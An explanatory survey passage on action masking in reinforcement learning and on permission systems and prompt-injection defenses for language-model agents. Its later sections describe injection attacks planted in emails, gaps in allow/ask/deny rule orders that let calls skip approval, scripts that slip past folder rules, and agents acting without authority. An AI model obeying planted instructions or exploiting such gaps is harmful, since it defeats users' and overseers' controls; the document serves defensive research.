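The agent keeps track of every set of weights that fits the scores it has seen. A pair is *certified valid* if every such set gives it a positive score and *certified invalid* if every such set gives it a negative score. Otherwise, it is uncertain.

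Suppose the squares of two weights sum to at most 1. The agent tries action A and sees a score of 0.9. The first weight must be 0.9, so the second lies between −0.44 and 0.44.

| Action | Features | Possible scores | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.9 | certified valid |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.44 to 0.44 | uncertain |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.46 to 1.34 | certified valid |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1.34 to −0.46 | certified invalid |

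One attempt has shown whether three actions are valid, and one more informative attempt would show whether B is. In general, d informative attempts are enough, however many states and actions there are. Reboul and colleagues make a related objection to penalties. A single attempt is enough to establish permanently whether an action is valid, but a penalty mixes that certain answer with noisy rewards, as if the agent had to estimate both by averaging.

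They measure performance by *regret*, the total gap between the best possible expected return and the agent's expected return over T episodes. Each episode has H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. They prove that for any algorithm there are problems with an expected regret of at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The proof uses a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. Opening a wrong door ends the episode with no reward and gives no information about which of the other doors is valid. With 10 doors and 20 steps, an agent opens 4.5 wrong doors on average, for a regret of 90, compared with the formula's minimum of 50.

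A simple algorithm called *version-space optimism* comes close to this limit. It assumes the most favourable mask that still fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that mask. Either the policy does as well as it would under the assumed mask, or the agent runs into an uncertain action and learns something new about the weights. The agent can learn something new at most d times, so the regret is at most H · min(T, d), or 220 in the example.

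### Testing actions where failure is cheap

Reboul and colleagues argue that these worst-case bounds don't show large differences between algorithms on ordinary problems. In a simplified version of their example, the agent also knows a safe corridor that earns 18 points. It can test one of the same 10 doors at the far end, in the last step. The right door brings the total to 19, and a wrong one leaves it at 18. Opening the right door at the start of the episode would earn 20.

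An optimistic agent values each untried front door at 20 and the corridor at no more than 19, so it never enters the corridor. It loses 20 points for each wrong door, for an average total of 90. An agent that tests doors at the end of the corridor loses 2 points for each wrong door and 1 for the right one, for an average total of 10. In the paper's version, the agent must first find the corridor by trying front doors, so it also has some failures that lose 20 points each.

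Their second algorithm, *λ-planning*, finds such opportunities by calculating a price for exploration:

λ = smallest value, over all plans, of (best return still possible − reward earned before the test) / (probability of reaching a test)

The best return still possible is the return under the most favourable remaining mask. Before the test, the plan uses only actions certified as valid. The ratio is (20 − 0)/1 = 20 for a front door and (20 − 18)/1 = 2 for the corridor, so the agent takes the corridor. The expected regret is at most the expected sum of these ratios, each multiplied by the number of new directions of the weights that the agent learns at that ratio.

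Reboul and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of one mask helps with another. They simulated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, and told the agent that the new mask's weights lay within a set distance of the old ones. Both algorithms had much lower regret than when they started from scratch. λ-planning usually did better than optimism, especially when the masks were close, because it then started with more certified actions. Its lead grew over a sequence of five tasks. An old mask also helped when the agent had only partly learned it.

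These simulations satisfied all the assumptions of the theory, so they do not show how the algorithms perform when an assumption fails. Exact scores are an especially strong assumption, since many real checks return only yes or no. If the agent had learned only that A was valid, it would have known that the first weight was positive, but C and D would both have remained uncertain. The scores must also be a weighted sum of the known features. Otherwise, the agent may certify a good action as invalid, and neither algorithm would then try it.

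### Predicting the mask from the state

If the true mask is available during training, the agent does not have to find out by trial which actions are valid. Zabounidis and colleagues train an agent with the true mask and also train it to predict that mask. Their *feasibility classifier* shares its hidden layers with the policy and outputs the probability that each action is valid. When the classifier supplies the mask, the program allows actions with a probability above 0.5.

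The side task changes what the hidden layers represent. An agent with only a mask doesn't need to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't, because the mask removes the invalid actions. The correlation between the network's activations in these two kinds of state was about 0.8 or higher with the mask alone and about 0.4 with the classifier. For "descend" early in training, the classifier reduced the correlation only to between 0.65 and 0.7.

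Zabounidis and colleagues weight the classifier's errors by their effect on the policy:

w_a(s) = π(a|s) · |log π′(a|s) − log π̂(a|s)|

Here π′ uses the true mask and π̂ uses the predicted one. Wrongly removing an action with a probability of 0.5 counts hundreds of times more than wrongly removing one with a probability of 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on errors that would change the agent's behaviour, such as removing "descend" at a staircase. The paper compares this loss with *focal loss*, which gives extra weight to cases the classifier finds difficult but does not depend on the policy.

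The table shows the average returns in Craftax. The last three columns are for agents trained with both the true mask and a classifier.

| Network | Trained without a mask | True mask, no classifier | Focal loss, predicted mask | Policy-weighted loss, true mask | Policy-weighted loss, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
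| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 21.2 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With predicted masks, weighting errors by their effect on the policy worked much better than focal loss. The hybrid network's return was 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, a drop of 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the return of an agent trained without a mask. In a separate set of runs, the gap between true and predicted masks was within 5%. The drop was about 4% for the recurrent network and close to zero for the feedforward one.

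In Craftax, agents with predicted masks ended within 2 points of agents that had never used a mask on all three networks, so the learned mask did little for the final return. But it gives designers explicit predictions that they can inspect and correct, and training with the true mask speeds up early learning. In another experiment, a classifier reached 99% accuracy whether or not the agent trained with the true mask, so a designer who wants only the predictor can train the agent without the mask.

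Agents trained with the true mask but no classifier scored −0.9 in the tests with predicted masks, roughly what an agent would score by losing all its health and achieving nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues take this as evidence that masked agents fail when the mask is gone. But these agents had no trained classifier to predict the masks, so the score may reflect arbitrary masks from an untrained one. Huang and Ontañón's µRTS agents, which had no mask in their final test, kept some of their skill.

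### Learning to read the state

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) starts from rules that the designer knows but the program cannot apply. In one of its tasks, Visual Sudoku, the agent sees a grid of handwritten digits and fills in one cell per step. The designer supplies a list of statements, such as "cell (1,1) contains a 1", and uses them to write a precondition for each action. The agent has to learn which statements are true of an image.

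The method works as follows:

1. Before training, a program compiles the designer's constraints into a logic circuit. The circuit gives zero probability to impossible readings of the grid, such as one where a cell contains both a 1 and a 2.
2. A neural network looks at the image and sets the probabilities of the remaining readings.
3. The program takes the most probable reading, checks every action's precondition against it and masks the actions that fail.
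4. After the agent acts, the environment reports whether the move broke a constraint. The program compares this answer with the probability it had given to the action's precondition and adjusts the network.

The agent needs only one yes-or-no answer per move, so nobody has to label the digits. The rules also let it learn about several actions from one mistake. In a test where it was trained on a single failed move, the method lowered the probabilities of four related actions, whereas an agent that learned from a cost signal lowered only the probability of the action it had tried.

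Han and colleagues compared the method with six others on 16 tasks, including Sudoku, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It earned the highest reward or tied for it on every task. Depending on the task, between 0.1% and 6.1% of its episodes contained a violation. On the largest Visual Sudoku, with a 5×5 grid, the rate was 2.5%, compared with 100% for ordinary PPO and 54% for a method that learns a soft mask. PPO had no access to the preconditions, which explains part of the gap. When Han and colleagues replaced the logic circuit with an ordinary neural network, training became very unstable.

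### Which methods suit unsafe actions?

Han and colleagues write that their "infeasible" actions can include unsafe or unethical ones. Their Sudoku agent can write a repeated digit, so the action is forbidden rather than invalid. But the agent learns from violations and commits the most early in training, when the network cannot yet read the digits, so training on unsafe actions would have to take place in a simulator. The violations that remain after training would also be too frequent for many uses. The mask also relies on a single reading of the image, which is a weakness. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that works from a set of possible states instead, although its guarantee depends on careful calibration and on assumptions about the data.

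The action elimination network is less suitable, because it keeps an action until the agent has tried it often enough to show that it is bad. A designer could reverse the rule and remove each action until there is evidence that it is safe. That would prevent accidents, but the agent would collect no evidence about the removed actions unless it had another way to learn about them.

Exact validity scores offer such a way. In the four-action example, an agent that takes only certified valid actions can try C, whose score reveals the second weight. The agent then knows whether B is valid without risking an invalid action. Reboul and colleagues note that certified actions can still provide information, but both of their algorithms try uncertain actions on purpose, and λ-planning chooses its tests by how much reward they give up rather than the harm they might do. A version that took only certified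 actions would need at least one action known to be safe at the start, as well as scores that are exact and linear.

Theoretical papers on hard safety limits also differ on whether an agent can avoid violations while it learns. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) gives an algorithm that stays within the limit at every step of learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) instead recommends exploring aggressively at first so that later episodes are safer. In its setting, total violations must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The results are compatible only because their assumptions differ, so a designer has to check which assumptions fit the task.

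The feasibility classifier is better suited to unsafe actions, since its labels come from a rule in the simulator and the agent can learn an action's label without taking the action. However, the threshold of 0.5 would need to be raised, because it treats both kinds of mistake alike. A higher threshold would let through fewer unsafe actions but remove more safe ones. The loss would also have to account for harm, because it currently gives little weight to an action that the policy rarely chooses, even if taking that action once would be a disaster.

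A shield computed from a model before training, like those of Pranger and Könighofer, avoids learning by trial but requires the model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes *dynamic shielding*, which learns an approximate safety model alongside the policy, so its early restrictions are based on little data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a fixed set of past data and knowledge of which states are unsafe. It calculates the worst-case probability that each action leads to a violation, and the agent takes no actions in the real environment until training is over. If the data contain few examples of a safe action, its worst-case probability of a violation may still be high. The shield would then remove the action, and the agent could not discover the mistake by trying it.

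## Are permission systems for language-model agents a form of masking?

Most permission systems for language-model agents are not masks, because they let the model write any request and then decide whether to run it. They resemble the post-posed shields described earlier. Some agents also restrict what the model can write, which is action masking in the strict sense.

### How a language model uses tools

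A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request for a separate program to run a named function with given arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a cycle in which the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, and the application runs the function and sends back the result. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

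The model writes a tool call one token at a time, like any other text. A call might consist of an opening marker, the name `read_file` and the argument `notes.txt`. A designer can therefore restrict two kinds of action: the choice of each token, which only adds to the text, and the finished call, which can change something outside the text.

### Four places to restrict a tool

Suppose an agent has to work with files but must not delete any. Its designer can enforce this at four points.

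A developer can leave the `delete_file` tool out of the prompt. The definitions in a model's prompt specify which tools it has, so it will rarely call a tool that isn't defined there. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers hide built-in tools this way. Hiding a tool is not masking, because it changes the network's input and leaves every token with some probability. The model could still write the tool's name, perhaps after seeing it in a document, and the application would then have to reject the call.

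The designer can also block the tool's tokens during generation. Before the model picks each token, a program masks every token that could only lead to a forbidden call. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) uses the same formula as for π′ to make text follow a formal grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts masking with prompting and fine-tuning, which only make unwanted text less likely. Masking guarantees that the model can't write the forbidden text, but as with any mask, the model might still be likely to write it if the mask were removed.

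A third method is to check the finished call. The model writes the call to `delete_file`, and the application refuses to run it. This is a post-posed shield. In most products, "permissions" refers to this kind of check.

Finally, the designer can limit what the running process can reach, for example with a *sandbox*, in which the operating system blocks access to certain folders or the network. The application tries to run the call, but the deletion fails. This changes the environment rather than the agent's choice, turning a forbidden action into an invalid one.

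| Where the restriction applies | Can the model write the call? | What stops the deletion | Equivalent in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, but it rarely will | The application has no such tool to run | A change to what the agent observes |
| Token generation | No | The mask | Action mask |
| Finished call | Yes | The application's permission check | Post-posed shield |
| Running process | Yes | The operating system | A change to the environment |

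### How Manus masked its tools

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes a token mask used in Manus, a general-purpose agent product that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. Ji, the chief scientist of Manus, gives two reasons not to add or remove tools during a task. His team had tried loading tools only when the agent needed them.

The main practical reason is cost. A model's calculations for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Providers cache these calculations and reuse them while the beginning of the text stays the same. Tool definitions usually come near the beginning, so changing them forces the provider to process almost everything again. At the prices Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $0.30 from the cache and $3 without it. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, one change to the tool list would raise the input cost of the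 next step from 3 cents to 30. Manus reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes, so its total cost depends heavily on the price of input.

Removing tools also confuses the model. Its earlier calls to a removed tool stay in the conversation, but the prompt no longer defines that tool. According to Ji, the model may then write calls in the wrong format or invent tools.

Manus therefore kept all its tools in the prompt. A *state machine*, a program that tracks which stage the task has reached, determined which tools were available, and the system masked the tokens of the others. For example, Manus has to reply to a new message from the user before it takes any action, so it cannot call a tool at that point. Ji's team also gave the names of related tools a shared prefix, such as `browser_` for browser tools and `shell_` for command-line tools, so the system could allow or block a whole group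 by its prefix.

The simplest way to do this is to *prefill* the response, which means writing the start of it for the model. If the application prefills only the marker that opens the model's turn, the model can either reply or call a tool. If the application also adds the marker that opens a tool call, the model has to call one. If it then adds `browser_`, the model has to complete the name of a browser tool. Prefilling works like a mask that allows only one token at each prefilled position. It doesn't restrict the tokens that follow, so without another mask the model could still write the name of a browser tool that doesn't exist.

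In a webinar later in 2025 (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*), Ji said that most of his July post still held, but that Manus now gave the model only a small, fixed set of functions, such as reading files, running shell commands and searching the web. The model ran its other tools as programs, using shell commands. This keeps the tool list short and stable, but it makes a mask on tool names much less useful. A speech-recognition program and a file converter, for example, both run through the same shell tool, so a mask on tool names can't allow one and block the other.

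### What model providers offer

Developers who use a model through a provider's interface usually can't change its logits, so they depend on the settings the provider offers. OpenAI lets them require a tool call, force a call to a particular tool, or forbid tool calls. Another setting, `allowed_tools`, limits the model to a subset of the tools while leaving the full list in the prompt. OpenAI recommends this setting to keep the cache intact, which was also Ji's main reason for masking.

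Google offers a similar setting. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API*, a developer can list the allowed function names and choose whether the model must call one of them or may also reply in ordinary language. The change that added such a list to one of Google's code libraries is titled *feat(vertexai/genai): constrained decoding (#9731)*. "Constrained decoding" is the usual term for masking tokens, which suggests that Google enforces the list during generation and not only by instructing the model.

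Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four options: the model may call any tool or none, must call some tool, must call one particular tool, or cannot call any. No option limits the model to a subset, so a developer who wants to restrict Claude to three tools out of ten has to change the tool list or check the calls after Claude writes them. Switching between options also requires the provider to process the messages again, although the tool definitions stay in the cache.

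Anthropic forces a tool call by prefilling the response. Requests that force a call fail with the Claude Mythos Preview model and with the manual setting for extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic notes that adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason, does not by itself prevent forced calls.

Providers can mask a tool's arguments as well as its name. OpenAI's "strict" setting makes arguments follow a format the developer defines, which can include a fixed list of permitted values. If the `folder` argument can only be "drafts" or "published", the model can't write "payroll" there. For tools that take free text, the developer can supply a grammar, such as a pattern for dates, and OpenAI restricts sampling to text that fits it.

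Masks that enforce an output format can also block tools by accident. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines models that must produce output in JSON, a common data format. If the tokens of a tool call do not fit the required JSON, the mask excludes them, and the agent cannot call its tools. The paper suggests that the same could happen to other special tokens, such as those that agents use to communicate with each other.

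### Why masking tokens differs from conditioning on the allowed tools

Masking whole tool names would preserve the model's relative preferences among the allowed tools, as π′ does, but masking token by token generally does not.

Suppose an agent has three tools: `shell_run` and `browser_read`, which are allowed, and `browser_pay`, which is forbidden. The model starts the tool name with `shell_` with probability 0.6 and with `browser_` with probability 0.4. After `browser_`, it chooses `browser_pay` 90% of the time and `browser_read` 10% of the time.

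| Tool | Without a mask | Masking token by token | Conditioning on the allowed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shell_run` | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9375 |
| `browser_read` | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.0625 |
| `browser_pay` | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

When the model writes the first part of the name, the token mask has to allow both prefixes because each can lead to an allowed tool. Their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. If the model writes `browser_`, the mask removes `pay`, leaving `read` as the only continuation. The agent therefore picks `browser_read` 40% of the time.

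*Conditioning* takes the model's probabilities for complete names and rescales those of the allowed names to sum to 1. The allowed names have a total probability of 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, so `browser_read` gets 0.04 / 0.64, or 6.25%. Resampling whole names until an allowed one comes up would give the same distribution and take about 1.6 attempts on average.

To condition while generating one token at a time, a program would have to look ahead:

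p(v | prefix, allowed) ∝ p(v | prefix) · h(prefix + v)

Here v is the next token, and h is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to complete an allowed name. In the example, h is 1 after `shell_` and 0.1 after `browser_`, so the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A token mask checks only whether h is greater than zero. Alpay and Senturk use an example that gives the same two results, 0.4 and 0.0625, to prove that masking and conditioning can differ. They also show that the size of the distortion depends on how much h varies among the permitted tokens.

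Neither method selects the forbidden tool, so if the rule covers everything dangerous, the difference affects only which allowed tool the agent uses, not safety. In the example, 36 of the 40 percentage points for `browser_read` come from cases where the model would otherwise have made a payment. Reading a page in those cases might be a reasonable substitute or pointless.

Manus's prefixes avoid the distortion when the system allows or blocks a whole group. Apart from mistakes in the name, h is then either 1 or 0 after each prefix, so the token mask gives the same result as conditioning. With a short list of tools, a program could calculate the probability of every complete name. Longer text has far too many possible continuations for this, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls exact conditioning "generally impractical". *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes an approximate correction. In its example,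 the model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings, so conditioning would give each one a probability of 1/17, but token masking does not.

*GrammarRL* deals with the distortion through training. It treats the masked process as the policy and updates the model according to the reward for each complete output, so the model can learn to avoid a prefix if the mask tends to force a poor ending on it. Training also uses the same process that generates the text, which is one of the conditions for a correct policy gradient.

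### Allow, ask and deny rules

Permission rules apply to the finished call. A rule can allow it, deny it or refer it to a person, and several rules may match the same call, so their order matters. In the Claude Agent SDK, a call passes through up to six steps:

1. *Hooks*, which are checks that the developer has written, examine the call. A hook can deny it. If a hook approves the call, the deny and ask rules still apply.
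2. *Deny rules* block every call that matches them, whatever the other settings are.
3. *Ask rules* send a matching call to the application's approval function, which can ask a person. This happens even in the mode that otherwise skips approval.
4. The *permission mode* can settle the call. "Bypass permissions" approves almost everything that reaches this step, while "accept edits" approves changes to files in the working folder. The default mode passes the call on.
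5. *Allow rules* approve matching calls. Some calls need no rule, such as reading a file in the working folder.
6. The *approval function* decides any call that is left. In "don't ask" mode, the SDK denies the call instead.

Two other modes change who reviews a call. In "plan" mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan, and its attempts to edit files generally go to the approval function. In "auto" mode, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands and allows or blocks them.

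In this system, putting a tool on the allow list only approves it in advance. Unlisted tools can still run, whereas a mask's allow list would exclude them. If a developer allows only the `Read` tool but selects "bypass permissions", Claude can still edit files and run shell commands. The closest equivalent to a mask is an allow list combined with "don't ask" mode, which denies most unlisted calls but still lets through those that never need approval, including read-only shell commands.

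Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses a different order for its own agent. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the safety mode and on whether the call looks safe, destructive or neither. In "balanced" mode, for example, safe calls run and all others need approval.

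Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep cloud services running, also checks deny, allow and ask rules in that order. *Tool Access Policies* explains that an administrator can set all three kinds of rule for the whole system, while rules for one agent or one conversation can only allow. Hooks come before everything else. If an administrator's hook approves a call, the call runs even if a deny rule matches, and the system records the override.

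| Situation | Claude Agent SDK | Docker's agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hook approves the call and a deny rule matches | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| An allow rule and an ask rule both match | Needs approval | Runs | Runs |
| Only an ask rule matches, in the most permissive mode | Needs approval | Runs, unless the rule belongs to the current session | Runs |

Putting allow rules before ask rules lets a person skip repeated approvals. Microsoft's example is a user who has already checked a tool and allows it for the rest of one conversation. But this order also lets a broad allow rule cancel a narrower ask rule. Under Anthropic's order, adding an allow rule cannot switch off an ask rule.

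All three systems apply deny rules before allow rules, so a developer can't use an allow rule to make an exception to a denial. For example, if a Docker user denies every command that starts with `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights), an allow rule for `sudo apt update` has no effect.

### One set of rules in three systems

Suppose each system has three tools: `read_file`, `write_file` and `shell`. The developer writes three rules:

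- deny `write_file`
- allow `shell`
- ask about `shell` if the command starts with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server

The table is for Claude in its default mode, Docker in its balanced mode and Azure in its "Review" mode, in which ask rules require a person's approval. It applies when no hook does and the file to be read is in the working folder.

| Call | Matching rules | Claude Agent SDK | Docker's agent | Azure SRE Agent |
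|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, notes.txt | none | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `write_file`, notes.txt | deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `shell`, git status | allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `shell`, git push | allow, ask | Needs approval | Runs | Runs |

The same rules therefore let the agent upload code without approval in two of the three systems. To prevent this in Docker's or Microsoft's system, the developer can replace the general allow rule with one that covers only `git status`. The upload then matches only the ask rule. Microsoft's system pauses for approval in Review mode. In Docker's balanced mode, the decision passes to the safety mode, which asks about any command it does not recognise as safe.

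A mask on tool names could only partly reproduce these rules. It would assign 1 to `read_file` and 0 to `write_file`, but neither value would be right for `shell`, because the rules don't treat all shell commands the same way.

Fixed rules also apply in the same way at every point in a task, whereas a mask normally depends on the state. A rule based only on the current call can't require an agent to check the distance before booking a flight. Manus's state machine can make a tool available at one stage and block it at another. Hooks can do something similar if the developer writes them to check what has happened so far.

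### "Ask" is a third value

A mask can only allow or forbid an action, while a permission rule can also leave the decision to a person. That decision may depend on who is asked and what they know. The person makes it only after the model has written the whole call, so a mask applied before the model chooses can't include it.

The permission mode can turn "ask" into one of the other two values. Claude's "don't ask" mode denies every call that would need approval, so "ask" works like a zero. Azure's "Autonomous" mode approves the calls covered by an ask rule, so "ask" works like a one. A developer who tests an agent with a person present and then runs it unattended has therefore changed what the rules permit without editing them.

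### A denial is text that the model reads

A permission system normally returns a notice to the model when it denies a call, whereas a mask removes an action without giving the agent any sign that it was missing. Docker's agent, for example, returns an error, which becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the conversation because, in his team's experience, the model is then less likely to repeat them.

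Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, tested how much this feedback helps. MENTOR is a shield for agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's rules for booking travel. It converts the procedure into formal rules and calculates which calls the agent can make and still complete the task correctly, as the shields described earlier calculate a safe set. In one example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything. If it tries to book a train first, the shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.

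This version, the *prompt shield*, works entirely through text. The *token shield* checks the finished call and gives the same advice, but it also masks the tokens of unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that begin a useful call. The table shows the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, for two sets of tasks from the AgentOrca benchmark.

| Model | Bank: no shield | Bank: prompt shield | Bank: token shield | Healthcare: no shield | Healthcare: prompt shield | Healthcare: token shield |
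|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

Both shields helped every model, but the prompt shield did better in all eight comparisons, though only slightly for Qwen3.6. On another benchmark, MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the written advice, and the token shield raised its success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Anand and colleagues conclude that written feedback works best for stronger models that can act on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 gained more from the prompt shield on AgentOrca. The experiment also doesn't show whether the token shield did worse because of masking or because of the raised probabilities.

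Blocking calls without useful advice achieved much less. On MANTRA's retail tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded 16% of the time with no guard, 19% to 21% with three other guards, and 40% with MENTOR's prompt shield. Anand and colleagues found that agents with the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call. This resembles the tic-tac-toe agent that keeps choosing an occupied square, except that the language model receives an error message each time.

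A mask would prevent these repeated calls but would not indicate what the model should do instead. A denial gives the model information it can use to choose a permitted action or to look for another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

### Arguments make the list of actions open-ended

The masks in earlier sections covered a fixed list of actions, even in Dota 2, where the list was long. A tool call can contain any file name, message or program, so no list could include every possible call. Software can still calculate a mask for the next token, but it has to work out which complete calls each possible token could lead to.

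When the model writes a tool's name, MENTOR's token shield masks a token only if every name that token could lead to is unsafe. It treats a name as unsafe only if every call with that name is unsafe, so it would leave `shell` available in the example above, because `git status` is safe. When the model writes the arguments, the shield masks only tokens that would complete a value it has already identified as unsafe.

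Checking each argument separately can let a bad combination through, as separate masks for units and action types did in µRTS. Suppose an agent may email a brochure to anyone but the payroll file only to the finance director. Separate masks must allow customers as recipients and the payroll file as an attachment, so they can't stop the agent from sending that file to a customer. Choosing the arguments in sequence would also solve this, but Anand and colleagues check the whole call after the model finishes it.

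The text of a call may also not show what the call will do. In the Claude Agent SDK, a rule against editing a folder called "secrets" covers Claude's file tools and any shell commands that Claude Code recognises as writing to the folder, but it does not stop Claude from running a script that opens the files itself. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a more controlled case, where the model writes a program that calls other tools. The developer can specify for each tool whether the model may call it directly, from such a program, or both.

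A mask on the tokens of the shell command would have the same weakness as the rule, because the command might contain only the script's name. For these cases, Anthropic refers developers to the operating system's sandbox, which can block any program from writing to the folder.

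## How well do permission rules limit what a language-model agent can do?

Permission rules work well when they check the arguments of each tool call and each tool has only a few possible effects. On two benchmarks, such rules cut the success rate of attacks from 40% to 1% and from 70% to 4%. They limit an agent much less when a single tool can run any program, or when they leave the decision to a person who approves nearly everything.

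### What the benchmarks measure

Most tests use *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Researchers also measure *utility*, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a policy that blocked every call would stop every attack but make the agent useless.

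Attack success rates without a policy vary widely. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured 39.9% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messages and office work, but only 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports averages of 91% and 79% for four models in two agent designs. A low rate with a policy in place may therefore be due more to the model than to the policy. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, avoids this problem by testing the policy alone. It counts an attack as successful if the policy would permit it, whether or not a particular model would carry it out.

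Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that a judging model found violations in 9.7% of customer-service episodes run without a guard. The most common type was acting without authority, with 572 calls. In 338 of them the agent changed something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something the customer did not own (some calls involved both).

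### Policies that check arguments

Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to messages sent to that name. If another email then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

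A planted instruction could also mislead the model that writes the policy, so Progent checks each proposed change with a solver. This program can prove whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but changes that allow new calls need approval. A change that removes one permission and adds another has to need approval too, or an attacker could swap a harmless permission for a harmful one. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

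On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results show that the model wrote good policies but don't test whether the approval step works. They also tested a filter that removes whole tools before the task begins and ignores arguments. With this filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent, because the filter either blocked a tool the task needed or left it open to any use.

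CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also checks where each argument in a tool call came from. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot call tools, handles untrusted text such as web pages. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the program's interpreter records the source of every value and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each call. If a planted instruction changes the recipient of an email, the policy can block the call because the address came from an untrusted document.

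*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility as comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools.

An attack success rate of zero means only that no attack met the benchmark's definition of success. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into checks on tool calls. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 0% for a Gemma model and from 44.1% to 0% for a Llama model. But some payments planted by the attacker still went to the user's existing payees, and in the office tasks the Llama agent carried out deletions ordered by the attacker in nine cases. The benchmark did not count these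 as successful attacks. In one travel task, the Llama agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid.

Blocking can also leave an agent with no way to finish its task. *APPA* (2026) measured this on simulated office work. Without a policy, its agents reached a utility of 90% or more, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. With the policy, no attacks succeeded, but utility fell to 35.0% when the researchers removed the suggested remedies that normally accompany a block, and to 56.5% when they removed the agent's ability to hand part of the work to a separate branch.

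### Who writes the rules

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) compared rules written by people with rules written by a model. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should not get wet. With hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, compared with 79% of those in the worst category without rules. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

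AgentSpec tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes code, and the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The paper reports that the rules catch over 90% of unsafe programs. The rate passes 90% if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

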